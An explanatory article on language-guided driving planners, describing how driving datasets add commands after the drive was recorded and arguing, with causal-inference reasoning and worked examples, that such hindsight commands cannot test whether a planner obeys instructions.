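# Driving commands written after the drive, and why they cannot test whether a planner obeys

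## Logged drives, planners that take commands, and when the command was given

Research on language-guided driving studies autonomous vehicles that take commands in ordinary words. A passenger might ask the car to turn at the next corner or stop behind a parked van, and the software should then choose a path that does so. Developers train this software largely on recordings of people driving, which usually come without words. According to Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, most datasets that pair driving with language add the words after the drive, when an annotator or a program reviews it and writes a matching command or description. Researchers use these pairs to train the software and sometimes to test it.

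A person drives a car fitted with sensors up to an intersection where it may turn left or go straight, and turns left. An annotator later replays the recording and writes "turn left here". A researcher then gives the camera images from the approach and the annotator's sentence to a planner, the part of a driving system that outputs the vehicle's future path. The planner predicts a left turn. This prediction matches both the sentence and what the driver did, so it doesn't show whether the planner obeys commands.

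### What the recording contains and what the planner receives

A logged drive is a recording of sensor data and the path the driver took. In *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) published 1,000 drives of 20 seconds each, recorded by a car with six cameras, five radars and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a much larger collection with 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. It adds detailed maps, the tracks of other road users, and traffic light states, which the developers inferred from how traffic moved. The nuPlan drivers drove manually from a fixed starting point to a goal, along a route they knew beforehand.

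Some logged paths come from autonomous driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,021 segments of rare and difficult situations, drawn from Waymo logs that mix manual and autonomous driving. For a given moment in a segment, the dataset lists the car's positions over the past four seconds and, in the training and validation sets, over the next five. The log records only the one path the car took, whether a person or the software was driving.

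A planner need not accept language at all. The one in *PAVE* (2025) receives images from several cameras, six seconds of past motion and a label that reads "straight", "left", "right" or "unknown", and it predicts the next five seconds as 100 points. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, accepts free text as well. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the general form as

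$$a_t = H(F(x))$$

where *x* stands for everything the model receives at time *t*: camera images, sometimes lidar, a sentence such as "turn left at the next intersection", and the vehicle's own state, including its speed and steering angle. *F* is a large model that combines images with text, and *H* is a component that converts the result into an action *a*. The action may be a list of future positions, a profile of speed and curvature, or direct settings for steering, throttle and brake. Some models put out text instead, which other software has to translate into motion.

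OpenEMMA, for example, is an open-source VLA that receives images from the front camera and the car's recent motion. It first describes the scene in words, then lists two or three road users that matter, then states whether the car intends to turn or go straight, and finally outputs ten steps of speed and curvature, which together give a path. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer, 2026) adds a passenger's instruction by inserting a sentence into the scene-description prompt and telling the model to give that sentence priority unless it is unsafe. "Turn left here" would go into that prompt alongside the other inputs, which may also carry information about the coming turn, since a driver usually slows down before turning.

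### Scoring a path and driving it

Open-loop scoring is one of two ways to test a planner. The planner predicts a path from a moment in a fixed recording, and a program scores it. The path does not steer the car, as *NuPlan* (2021) specifies for its first task. Suppose a researcher pauses the recording when the car is ten meters from a corner, and the planner proposes a path into a lamppost. That path lowers its score, but the next frame still shows the view from where the human driver went.

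In closed-loop driving, a controller follows the proposed path in a simulator, and the planner has to continue from wherever the car ends up. The other vehicles may repeat their recorded movements, or they may react. Karnchanachari and colleagues offer both options. Their reactive vehicles adjust their speed to the car ahead, while pedestrians and cyclists replay the log. Logs also lack camera images from places the car never reached. The 2021 version of nuPlan did not address this problem, but more recent simulators reconstruct the recorded streets and render the missing views.

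The most common open-loop measure is average displacement error, or ADE, the mean distance in meters between the predicted path and the recorded one. In the notation of Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues,

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t \rVert_2$$

where *T* is the number of future points, ŷ with index *t* is the predicted position at point *t*, *y* with the same index is the recorded position, and the bars stand for the straight-line distance between the two. Take three points at the intersection, one second apart, with positions in meters ahead of the car and meters to its left. The figures are invented for illustration.

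| Seconds ahead | Recorded left turn | Predicted left turn, a little wide | Distance | Predicted path straight on | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | 0 m | (6, 0) | 0 m |
| 2 | (9, 4) | (10, 4) | 1 m | (12, 0) | 5 m |
| 3 | (10, 8) | (12, 8) | 2 m | (16, 0) | 10 m |

The wide left turn has an ADE of (0 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1 meter, and the path straight on has an ADE of (0 + 5 + 10) / 3 = 5 meters. The formula has no term for the command. If a passenger had asked to go straight on, the second path would have been the right one, but its ADE against this recording would still be 5 meters. Xu and colleagues make a related objection, that several futures may be reasonable at a given moment but ADE measures distance only from the one in the log. They instead had experts rate three alternative paths from 0 to 10. Some researchers also compute ADE in closed loop, where, as *Learning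 to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) points out, it measures how closely the car's behavior resembles the human's rather than how accurate a prediction was.

A good open-loop score does not guarantee good driving. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several structural reasons. Open-loop scoring places the planner only in situations that the expert driver reached, often penalizes valid alternatives, and typically lacks any response from other traffic. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier findings that ADE does not correlate reliably with closed-loop driving scores. The paper itself examines a different metric, the composite score of NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks a plan for collisions, progress, and other qualities. That score ranked methods in nearly the same order as a closed-loop benchmark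 (a rank correlation of 0.90), but there were clear inversions and the comparison covered only eight methods.

The gap between planning and driving is especially clear on turns. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 269 turns from three simulators built on real driving logs. On the NAVSIM turns, where a model makes a four-second plan from one logged frame, the plans of four leading models succeeded 86 to 95 percent of the time. When the same models had to drive, they passed between 9 and 68 percent of the turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88 to 100 percent.

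Small heading errors explain part of the difference. Gao and colleagues checked how often one model, garage, planned a path whose point two seconds ahead fell outside a one-meter corridor around the human path. Inside junctions, this happened on 2 to 3 percent of frames when the model planned from the driver's recorded positions, and on 12 percent when it continued from its own. Rotating the car four degrees toward the inside of the turn at the junction entry caused garage to fail 3 of 17 turns that it otherwise passed. These are failures of driving skill and provide little evidence about whether a model would take a different turn on request. But because of them, a left turn predicted on a logged frame is weaker evidence than a completed left turn.

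Papers use the labels "open-loop" and "closed-loop" inconsistently. Hu and colleagues list NAVSIM under closed-loop evaluation, whereas Gao and colleagues stress that a model in NAVSIM never receives a view that its own plan produced. NAVSIM is open-loop under the definition used here.

### Commands before the maneuver and after it

A prospective command comes before the maneuver it asks for, and may come from a passenger, a navigation app or an experimenter. Someone writes a hindsight command after a drive has been recorded, to describe or "cause" what the driver had already done. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer call hindsight commands "retrospective" and distinguish the two kinds by what the speaker could know at the time.

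A passenger who says "turn left here" on the way to an intersection knows where she wants to go and has seen the road up to that point. She does not know whether the driver will hear her in time or whether a truck is blocking the side street. An annotator who writes the same words after the drive has watched the car complete the turn and may have seen things that only came into view halfway through it, but may not know where the driver was going.

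The two kinds of command also differ in timing. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer recorded drives in which a passenger gave directions while Google Maps, muted, logged its own prompts. On the 87 maneuvers that both announced, the passenger's first direction came a median of 22.8 seconds before the maneuver was complete, and the app's first prompt came 24.7 seconds before. The sample is small, with one passenger in one city, but each command became available to the driver at a definite time. A hindsight command is written after the drive, so anyone who trains a planner on it must decide when during the drive it should appear.

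Hindsight commands can come from people or from a few lines of code. For *doScenes*, Roy, Perisetla and colleagues (2024) had annotators replay nuScenes clips and write what a passenger would have told a taxi driver. Xu and colleagues computed the "left", "straight" and "right" labels in WOD-E2E from the route that the car drove over the following ten seconds, although the labels look like directions from a navigation system. At the intersection, the label would be "left" because the car went left.

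A command written after the drive is not necessarily a hindsight command in the sense used here. For *Talk2Car* (2019), crowdworkers watched nuScenes videos, chose a frame and an object in it, and wrote any command they liked, as long as a car could follow a path based on it. The commands did not have to match what the driver did. At the intersection, a worker could have written "pull over behind that van" even though the recorded car went on to turn left.

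### Three questions about one left turn

The planner's left turn at the intersection raises three questions, which discussions of language-guided driving easily run together.

1. Did the command cause the human's driving?
2. Does the planner's output depend on its command?
3. Is that output what the command asked for?

The first question is about the driver and the day of the recording. The answer depends on the order of events and on anything else that could have led the driver to turn, such as a planned route, the traffic or a closed road ahead.

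The second question concerns the trained planner, and the answer to the first does not settle it. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer note that a model may still learn to respond to new labels from a label that could not have caused a past drive. A researcher can test this by changing only the words, keeping the images and the car's recent motion fixed, and checking whether the predicted path changes. Such a change is called sensitivity, whether or not it is the change requested.

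The third question is whether the planner complies, meaning that its output carries out the command. Sensitivity and compliance can each occur without the other. A planner told to go straight on might drop its left turn and stop in the middle of the junction, in which case its output depends on the command but doesn't carry it out. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) motivates its benchmark with the opposite case, a planner that always turns left at a given intersection and so succeeds whenever the command happens to be a left turn.

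You et al. define instruction following as the ability to select and execute the behavior the passenger requests, among alternatives that are safe, legal and physically feasible, when the navigation route is absent or leaves the choice open. If a request conflicts with safety, under their definition the planner should give an appropriate safe response rather than obey literally. Because the definition includes execution, a path planned on a frozen frame can meet only part of it.

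## How commands are written for drives already finished

Anyone who adds commands to logged drives has to decide who writes them, what the writer may see, and how closely the words must fit the driving. In some projects, people write the commands after watching replays of the drives, while in others, software generates them from the recorded path or video. Projects make these choices so differently that "command" covers several kinds of text.

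### The taxi test

Recording real instructions is expensive. It takes a car with interior microphones, a way to line up speech with driving, and many hours of labeling the objects around the car. The nuScenes recordings already had sensor data and object labels, so Roy and colleagues only had to add instructions to make doScenes. Their annotators played back each of the 1,000 clips and applied what the researchers call the taxi test. An annotator imagines riding through the scene in a taxi and writes the instruction, if any, that the driver would have needed to drive as the video shows.

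At the intersection from the previous section, "turn left here" passes the test. "Follow the white van" would also pass if a white van had turned left just ahead. An annotator who thinks of several suitable instructions may enter them all, though most scenes have only one or two. If the car waits at a red light or stays in its lane with the traffic, the annotator may leave the field blank, because a taxi driver would do that without being told.

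Annotators also tagged each instruction for references to the scene. "Stop at the blue sign" gets a static tag and "follow the white van" gets a dynamic one. An instruction can have both tags or neither. Roy and colleagues rule out open-loop scoring for instructions with a dynamic tag, because a planner that follows a van has to keep track of where the van goes.

The name doScenes comes from do-calculus, Judea Pearl's system for reasoning about cause and effect. Roy and colleagues wanted instructions that would cause the recorded driving, but their annotators could only estimate what would have caused it, and the researchers call the result "only a proxy for a true signal". They recommend that future projects record real instructions with the driver's response. They caution that the instructions cover where the car should go but not its speed or style.

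Roy and colleagues report five annotators for doScenes. Roy, Tandon and colleagues (2026), in *doPlan*, a later paper from the same laboratory, count 2,450 instructions, apparently excluding blank entries. Both papers give the clip length as 12 seconds, but Caesar and colleagues, who made nuScenes, give 20 seconds, as does *Talk2Car*, which uses the same videos. The doScenes annotators may have watched shortened clips, or the 12-second figure may be a mistake. If they watched all 20 seconds, they could have mentioned events from the last eight.

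Even 12 seconds can be too long for one instruction, because a car in free-flowing traffic may complete the maneuver and drive into a different scene. Roy and colleagues therefore warn that an accurate response to an instruction may match only the first part of the recorded path.

### Longer stretches of driving

For doPlan, Roy, Tandon and colleagues applied the taxi test to longer stretches from the training portion of nuPlan. A program chose the stretches at random, regardless of what happened on the road. For a recording of length *T*, it drew a duration between 30 seconds and *T*, then a starting point that left room for that duration. The stretches that received instructions last 30 to 508.8 seconds, with a median of 80.4. They may overlap, so one annotator's stretch might begin just before a left turn and another's two minutes earlier.

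Nineteen annotators, all licensed drivers, wrote the text. They saw eight synchronized camera views and a map, aligned with the car's heading, that showed upcoming turns and nearby landmarks. They could replay the whole window before writing, but could not see what others had written about it. Of their 6,549 submissions, 1,395 (21 percent) contained no instruction, which left 5,154 that did. The researchers removed exact duplicates and faulty records, but did not have a second person check every instruction.

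An annotator might write "turn left at the next intersection" for a short window. In the paper's example of a longer one, the car stays in its lane past some construction and then moves left for an exit. In both cases, doPlan stores the window and the words but not when a passenger would have spoken. Roy, Tandon and colleagues warn against treating the first frame as that moment.

### Descriptions turned into orders, and requests nobody carried out

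The Honda Research Institute-Advice Dataset (HAD) is older than the taxi test, and its procedure was more mechanical. In *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles*, Kim, Misu and colleagues (2019) took 5,675 videos of about 20 seconds each, mostly of city driving around San Francisco Bay, and asked annotators to take the viewpoint of a driving instructor. Each annotator described what the driver was doing and, separately, what the driver should pay attention to.

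One description of a driver's actions reads "The driver went straight and stopped at an intersection." The researchers changed the sentence to the present tense and then to an order, "Go straight and stop at an intersection." A second annotator corrected spelling and grammar. The team produced 25,549 instructions about actions this way. It also collected 20,080 sentences about attention, such as one about a pedestrian with a stroller in the crosswalk. These remained statements, which direct the planner's attention without requesting a maneuver.

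Kim and colleagues call all of this text "advice" and distinguish it from explicit commands, which they consider problematic when a passenger isn't fully watching the road. But the rewritten action sentences are hindsight commands as defined here, because their content comes from the recorded drive. Unlike taxi-test instructions, they can include actions few taxi passengers would ask for, such as stopping at an intersection, because the HAD annotators described whatever the driver did.

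The workers who wrote Talk2Car's commands had watched each video to the end and knew what the car went on to do, but their commands did not have to match the recorded drive. One worker wrote "Turn around and park in front of that vehicle in the shade", though the car in the video may have driven straight past.

Two reviewers had to approve each of the 11,959 commands and the box around the object it mentioned. This was enough for Talk2Car, which was meant to test whether software can find the object that a passenger means. The first release did not include a path for the car to follow, although the authors planned to add one. Anyone who pairs these commands with the paths in nuScenes is therefore matching things that the workers never tried to match.

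### Labels from software

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Predictive Model for Autonomous Driving*, paired driving video with text that includes a command to the car. They assembled 2,059 hours of video, most of it from YouTube, to train GenAD, a model that predicts the next few seconds of video from one or two starting frames and the text. For the 4.7 hours from Talk2Car, they kept the commands workers had written and corrected only capitalization and punctuation. Some of those clips may therefore show a car doing something other than what the text requests.

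The rest of GenAD's commands are mostly derived from the driving. For nuScenes and nuPlan, where the path is on record, Yang and colleagues calculated the command from the path. The YouTube videos come without a path, so the researchers trained a classifier to estimate, from the motion between frames, which of 14 actions the car performs in each four-second clip. A dictionary then converts the action into words. For a left turn, the training program picks at random from phrases such as "Turn left", "Make a left turn" and "Steer to the left", so the choice of phrase carries no information about what anyone wanted. Each clip includes the frames that GenAD has to predict, so the command describes motion that the model has not yet received as images.

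Another approach is to give a language model the car's future path when it labels a drive. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) used a 72-billion-parameter model to label Waymo and CoVLA drives. For each moment, the model received three camera frames from the last second, the car's path over the past four seconds, and its actual path over the next five. It also received a label for the intended direction, which in the Waymo data comes from the route the car went on to take.

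The labeling model then marked which kinds of object mattered to the car's path, such as pedestrians or construction, and wrote a short explanation of why the driver took that path. Finally, it chose one term for speed ("keep", "accelerate" or "decelerate") and one for the maneuver, from a list that includes "left_turn", "yield" and "lane_follow". Rowe and colleagues obtained about 240,500 labels in a day, without any human checking. They showed the model the future path because this made the text agree much better with the recorded driving.

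For the left turn at the intersection, the labeling model would choose "left_turn" because the future path shows the car turning. Poutine, the planner that Rowe and colleagues trained on the labels, learns to produce the objects, explanation and maneuver term itself before it predicts a path. So although the prompt calls the maneuver term a "command", it does not serve as a passenger's request.

*CoVLA* (2024) presents a dataset of 10,000 video clips, over 80 hours in total, with captions for individual frames generated by an automated pipeline. The captions describe the surroundings and the car's maneuvers, so they depend on the driving, but they are not requests. Rowe and colleagues replaced them because they found the originals too similar to one another in meaning.

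Accounts conflict on when the commands in L2D (Learning to Drive) were written. In *Automated Data Curation Using GPS & NLP to Generate Instruction-Action Pairs*, Roque, Maquiling and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset of drives by instructors and learners in sixty vehicles across thirty German cities. They write that natural-language instructions guided these drivers, which would make the commands prospective. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer write instead that the makers of L2D constructed navigation-style language from routes already logged, which would make them hindsight commands. Greer is an author of both papers. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer's later account is more specific about where the sentences came from, and the earlier paper also lists CoVLA as human-annotated, contrary to CoVLA's own description, so L2D probably belongs with the hindsight datasets.

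Commands for finished drives can also draw on real speech. In *Conditional Driving from Natural Language Instructions*, Roh, Paxton and colleagues (2019) had pairs of people play a driving game. One player drove without knowing the map, and the other gave spoken or written directions to a goal. The researchers made templates from these exchanges, which yielded sentences such as "take the second left".

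The training drives came from an autopilot that roamed a simulated town and chose a direction at random at each intersection. The researchers cut its path into pieces by the turn it had taken and paired those pieces with sentences from the templates. The wording came from people directing a driver in real time, but the autopilot never received the sentences, which were matched to turns it had already made.

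### Later events in the wording

An annotator who has watched a whole drive can include how it ends in the command. The doScenes paper illustrates its data with a clip labeled "Turn left, then slow down and turn slightly right to avoid road obstruction." A passenger could say this before the corner if she could already see the obstruction or knew about it from an earlier drive. Otherwise she would say "turn left" and perhaps mention the obstruction once it came into view. A reader cannot tell from the label alone whether a passenger could have known about the obstruction before the turn.

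doPlan has the same uncertainty over longer periods. Its annotators could refer to anything that a passenger might reasonably know about the route, including landmarks farther on. Roy, Tandon and colleagues defend this choice on the ground that real passengers know their destinations and often know the streets. But they also acknowledge that the dataset does not separate such knowledge from what is visible at the time.

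One experiment gives some idea of how much the words depend on later driving. It used a program built on the image-and-text model CLIP and trained to match instructions to videos. For each drive, the program ranked 100 instructions, one written for that drive and 99 taken from other recordings. It ranked the right one first 13.9 percent of the time when given only the first five seconds of video, 17.8 percent with the first minute, and 23.1 percent with the whole window. A version given only the text ranked the right one first 1.3 percent of the time, close to the 1 percent expected by chance.

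The gain from 13.9 to 23.1 percent indicates that the instructions contain information about what happens after the opening seconds. The researchers count this as a success, since they wanted a dataset about plans that unfold over time. It also means that a planner at the start of the window may receive words whose meaning depends on things it has not yet encountered. The gain doesn't show how many of the instructions a real passenger could not have given, because a passenger on her way home could also name the third turn in advance.

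Martinez-Sanchez and Greer propose a more direct check. An annotator would see the video only up to the moment when someone actually gave a direction, and would judge whether that footage could justify the hindsight text. They have not reported results. The check would also need a rule for route knowledge, or it would wrongly reject directions from passengers who know the way.

Software can also leak information about the future into its labels, even when it receives no later images. The model that labeled Poutine's data was given the future path but only the frames up to the present. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked car two seconds after the last of those frames, and the driver brakes. The model has to give a reason for the braking without any image of the child, and it could name a cyclist who is already in view. The label would fit the path but give the wrong cause.

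Longer windows also get longer instructions. In the shortest fifth of doPlan's windows, which last 30 to 45 seconds, instructions average 9.8 words. In the longest fifth, which last about 170 seconds or more, they average 27.8. The share that contain several sentences or the word "then" rises from 29 to 63 percent. An annotator has to cover the whole window in one submission, whereas a passenger can speak again at the next corner. The passenger whom Martinez-Sanchez and Greer recorded gave 135 instructions in 62 minutes, or about one every 28 seconds. An instruction that covers four minutes of driving may be a useful challenge for a planner, but it may not resemble how people direct a car.

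### When the command begins, and when there is none

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer treat an instruction as active from when the speaker finishes it until the car completes the maneuver or the same speaker gives a new instruction. A training example from their recordings therefore never includes words the driver had not yet heard.

Researchers choose the timing of hindsight commands. Kim and colleagues process a piece of advice once and leave it unchanged throughout the driving event. When Yang and colleagues train GenAD on single images, they attach a command written for a whole video to every frame in it. "Turn left" may then accompany one frame where the car is still 50 meters from the corner and another where it has already left the intersection.

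In doPlan, Roy, Tandon and colleagues matched 2,161 instructions to a maneuver in the driving log. The maneuver began a median of 24.6 seconds after the point at which they tested planners. This is not a natural lead time, because the interval usually starts at the edge of a randomly chosen window. Its similarity to the 24.7 seconds by which Google Maps announced maneuvers in the recordings of Martinez-Sanchez and Greer is a coincidence. The Google Maps interval starts with a spoken prompt and ends when the maneuver is complete, while the doPlan interval ends when the maneuver begins.

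For hindsight labels on their own drives, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer suggest comparing several artificial starting times, including the moment the passenger or app actually spoke, a fixed interval before the turn is complete, and just before the turn. They insist that nobody should present these as the times when someone spoke.

Procedures also differ in how they label ordinary driving. Under the taxi test, continuing in lane needs no instruction, so much of everyday driving has no text. In doPlan, a blank submission can mean that the annotator could think of no plausible instruction or that the scene was too simple to need one. A researcher cannot learn from either kind of blank whether a passenger on that drive would have spoken. Calculated labels usually have no blanks. Yang and colleagues estimate that 81.39 percent of the YouTube driving falls under "forward", with left and right turns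 at less than 2 percent each. Their dictionary supplies phrases such as "Go straight" for all the forward driving. The same second of steady driving might therefore have no command in doScenes and "Drive steady" in GenAD's data.

### One passenger and one app on the same 87 maneuvers

Live directions also vary in wording. Roque and colleagues, who recorded prompts from three navigation apps, give two versions of the same turn. One starts "In a quarter mile" and the other "At the stop sign", and both then name the street. A planner has to judge distance to follow the first and recognize a sign to follow the second. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer later compared directions for 170 maneuvers and found that Waze gave a distance for 79 percent, and Apple Maps and Google Maps for 48 percent.

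People differ from apps even more. The table compares the directions that the passenger and Google Maps gave for the same 87 maneuvers.

| Feature of the directions | Passenger | Google Maps |
|---|---|---|
| Names a road | 1.1% | 93.1% |
| Gives a distance | 0% | 34.5% |
| Mentions a fixed object | 52.9% | 67.8% |
| Uses a word such as "here" or "now" | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| Says to continue or follow the road | 36.8% | 1.1% |
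| Median distance between first direction and completed maneuver | 176 m | 196 m |

The passenger named a road for one of the 87 maneuvers, while Google Maps named one for 81. Another passenger, or the same one in another city, might well use street names. The two were much closer in timing, with a median difference in lead time of 0.3 seconds (95 percent confidence interval -1.1 to 2.0 seconds) when Martinez-Sanchez and Greer compared them maneuver by maneuver.

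The comparison shows how much a command's meaning can depend on when it is spoken, but it does not measure how hindsight changes language, because both sources spoke before the maneuver. "Right here" identifies a turn only if the listener knows where the car was when the passenger said it. A dataset that stores the words but not when they were spoken loses that information, and this passenger used such words for more than four maneuvers in ten. The passenger also often said to continue along the road, which an annotator applying the taxi test might well leave out.

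Four people have written hindsight annotations for the drives that Martinez-Sanchez and Greer recorded. Researchers could use these to compare how commands for the same turn are worded in advance and in hindsight, but Martinez-Sanchez and Greer have not yet reported that comparison.

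## Why the command and the drive always agree

A hindsight command and its drive form a finished pair before anyone runs a planner on them. A planner that predicts the left turn may have followed the words "turn left here" or merely continued what the driver had begun. Three premises explain why a matching pair cannot distinguish these cases:

1. The annotator sees the drive and chooses words that it satisfies.
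2. Each recorded scene contains one drive, so additional annotators add wordings and no alternatives.
3. The driver never heard the command, so a different command would have left the drive unchanged.

### Words chosen to fit the drive

A test of obedience normally starts with the command. A passenger says "turn left here", and an observer watches whether the car turns left. The result is informative because the driver may miss the turn or choose another street. In hindsight annotation, the annotator watches a video of the drive first and then writes a command to match it. If the annotator writes "turn right" for a video of a left turn, the mismatch is an annotation error, not evidence that the driver disobeyed.

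Suppose a researcher checks 100 hindsight commands against their drives and finds that 98 match. The two mismatches are annotators' mistakes, and the 98 matches show that the annotators paid attention. When software writes the commands, the match rate depends on the software instead. Xu and colleagues computed the direction labels in WOD-E2E from the route, so the labels agree with it. GenAD's commands for YouTube videos match the driving as often as the classifier identifies the maneuver correctly.

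The same agreement carries over into a planner's score. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer write *m*(ℓ) for the maneuver that a command ℓ requests. In a hindsight pair, apart from mistakes, *m*(ℓ) is the maneuver the driver made, so checking whether the planner did what the command asked is the same as checking whether it did what the driver did. Talk2Car is an exception because its workers could ask for things the recorded car never did, but for the same reason its recordings often contain no drive that carries out the request.

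### More wordings for one drive

Having more people write commands for the same video adds new wordings but no new maneuvers. If the car turns left, one annotator writes "turn left here", another "follow the white van", and a third "take the street before the bank". Nobody writes "go straight on", because each annotator writes a command to fit the left turn in the video.

In doPlan, the windows that received instructions total 169.1 hours, but they overlap so much that they cover only 50.9 hours of distinct driving. On average, each minute of that driving falls in more than three windows, each with its own instruction. When Roy, Tandon and colleagues had a program pick the right instruction out of 100, they drew the 99 wrong ones from other source logs, because an instruction from the same log might also have been right. The extra instructions can help a researcher check whether a planner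 copes with different phrasings, but a test of obedience would need an instruction that the recorded drive violates and a way to judge whether the planner carried it out.

A log records only the drive that happened, not the one that would have followed a different command in the same scene. Adding more sentences to the recording does not supply that missing counterfactual. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) make the general point that in real traffic the car takes exactly one action in each episode, so no camera can film what another action would have led to.

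Zhang and colleagues tested whether world models can supply the missing drive. These programs generate video of what a car's camera would show if the car followed a given path. The researchers used a simulator so that they could run the same episode twice with different paths and obtain the true alternative. They gave two world models the opening seconds of an episode and an alternative path. The generated videos did not match the true alternatives. In one example, a red car emerged from a side street in both simulated runs but was absent from the generated video. The models had received no frames from after the opening seconds, so they had no information about that car. A method that also used the later part of the original recording recovered much of what the generated videos had missed.

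Even a flawless world model could not establish how the driver would have responded to a different command, because someone has to supply the alternative path. The model could generate the view from a car that goes straight on, but that view would not prove that this driver would have taken that path on hearing "go straight on".

### A command that the driver never heard

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer express the third premise in symbols. *S* is the driving context just before a command takes effect, including camera images, recent motion and road layout. *A* is the path driven afterwards. *L* is a prospective command, *L′* is a hindsight command, and ℓ′ is one particular hindsight command, such as "turn left here". *P*(*A* | *S*) is the probability of each possible path given the context.

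The "do" operator distinguishes setting a variable's value from observing it. *P*(*A* | *L′* = ℓ′, *S*) describes the paths in recordings that annotators labeled "turn left here". *P*(*A* | do(*L′* = ℓ′), *S*) describes what the paths would be if someone put that label on every recording, whatever it showed. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) interprets do(*x*) as replacing the mechanism that normally determines a variable with one that fixes it at *x*. Here, the normal mechanism is an annotator who watches the recording and writes the label, and the replacement could be a script that puts "turn left here" on every recording.

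For a hindsight command, the script has no effect on the driving:

$$P(A \mid \mathrm{do}(L'=\ell'), S) = P(A \mid S)$$

Finding the label on a recording is nevertheless informative, so in general

$$P(A \mid L'=\ell', S) \neq P(A \mid S)$$

Suppose that in 100 recordings with similar contexts, 60 cars turned left and 40 went straight, and that the annotators labeled them all correctly. Every car labeled "turn left here" turned left, so the probability of a left turn given that label is 1. If the script overwrites all the labels with "turn left here", the probability drops to 0.6, the same as without any label, because still only 60 of the 100 cars turned left. The original labels predicted every maneuver perfectly, but they were written after the drives and could not have influenced the drivers.

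Pearl's do-calculus, after which Roy and colleagues named doScenes, gives the same result by a general procedure. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) presents three rules for converting between statements about interventions and statements about observations, each valid only when a diagram of causes meets certain conditions. In the diagram for a hindsight command, arrows run from the context to the path and from the path to the label, since the annotator watched the drive. Another arrow runs from the context to the label, because the annotator also saw the scene. To represent do(*L′* = ℓ′), one deletes every arrow that points to the label. No arrow leads away from the label, so it is then unconnected to the path, and the third rule permits dropping the do-term, which gives the equation above. The rule does not apply to a prospective command, because the arrow from the command to the path remains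 after the deletion.

The doScenes annotators imagined what a passenger might have said to bring about the drive, but the recording cannot confirm that anyone said it. A driver who turned left may have been following his usual route to work, with no instruction from the passenger.

A dataset stores the context, the command and the path in the same form whether the command was written before or after the drive. To tell whether the command could have influenced the path, a reader has to find out how the data was produced. The equation also applies only to the person who drove, and does not show whether training on such labels works.

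### Two missing responses

Statisticians have long dealt with the general form of this difficulty. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called it the fundamental problem of causal inference. He considered a unit *u*, such as a pupil in fourth grade, who may follow either a new arithmetic program *t* or the standard one *c*. The pupil's test score at the end of the year would be *Y*ₜ(*u*) after the new program and *Y*꜀(*u*) after the standard one. The effect of the new program on this pupil is the difference:

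$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

The pupil can spend that year in only one program, so a researcher sees only one of the two scores and can never observe the difference between them.

A prospective command fits this description. The unit is a particular driver approaching a particular intersection. A passenger may say "turn left here" or "go straight on", and the log records the driver's response to whichever command the passenger gave.

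With a hindsight command, the log lacks the driver's response to the written command as well as to the alternative, because he heard neither. He turned left unprompted, so he would probably have turned left if told to, but he might have changed lanes earlier, braked harder or asked which street was meant. The log contains only his response to hearing no command, which could count as a third condition. *8.2 Problem of causal inference* describes a parallel in medicine, where doctors see one of two possible outcomes for a patient they have treated and none for a patient they have yet to treat.

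Under Holland's definitions, the recorded path cannot be a response to the command. A response must be measured after the unit is exposed to the cause, but the car had completed its turn before the annotator began to type. Holland regards an effect that precedes its cause as meaningless within the causal model.

He describes two general ways around the problem. One relies on stability. A person can learn what a light switch does by leaving it off and then turning it on, as long as the lamp behaves the same from one minute to the next and the first trial doesn't affect the second. The other compares averages across many units, ideally with treatments assigned at random.

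Changing the command to see whether the driving changes is an unconvincing test for a human driver, who remembers the previous trial and meets different traffic on the next. It works much better for software, because a researcher can run a planner twice on the same images, once with "turn left here" and once with "go straight on", while keeping the model's weights and random seed fixed. The second run shows what the planner would have done under the other command, which can't be recovered for a human. Scoring a planner only on commands that match the recorded drive omits this second run.

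### One hundred approaches

In an invented example, a log contains 100 approaches to intersections where the car could legally and safely turn left or go straight on. In 90 of them, the car's lane position and braking show what the driver is about to do. In the other ten, they are misleading. For instance, the car slows for a pedestrian as if it were about to turn, then goes straight on. In all 100, the command was written after the drive and matches what the car did.

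One planner ignores commands and predicts the maneuver from lane position and braking. It is right in the 90 approaches with reliable cues and wrong in the other ten, so it scores 90. Another planner follows commands and ignores the cues, but it misreads one command in ten, so it also scores 90. The scores therefore don't show which planner obeys commands.

The researcher now swaps the commands, so that each specifies the maneuver the driver did not make, and scores each plan against the swapped command. The planner that ignores commands gives the same 100 outputs as before. In the 90 approaches with reliable cues, it repeats the driver's maneuver and fails. In the ten with misleading cues, it chooses the other maneuver, which matches the swapped command by coincidence, so it scores 10. If the junctions offered a third option, it could score less than 10, because some of those ten outputs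 might match neither command. The planner that follows commands still scores about 90, provided that it follows them equally well when the cues point the other way.

The result for the planner that ignores commands holds for any choice of numbers. It produces one output for each approach, and that output can satisfy at most one of two mutually exclusive commands. If it scores *k* out of 100 on matched commands, it can score at most 100 − *k* on swapped ones, so predicting human drivers better lowers the most it can score when the commands change.

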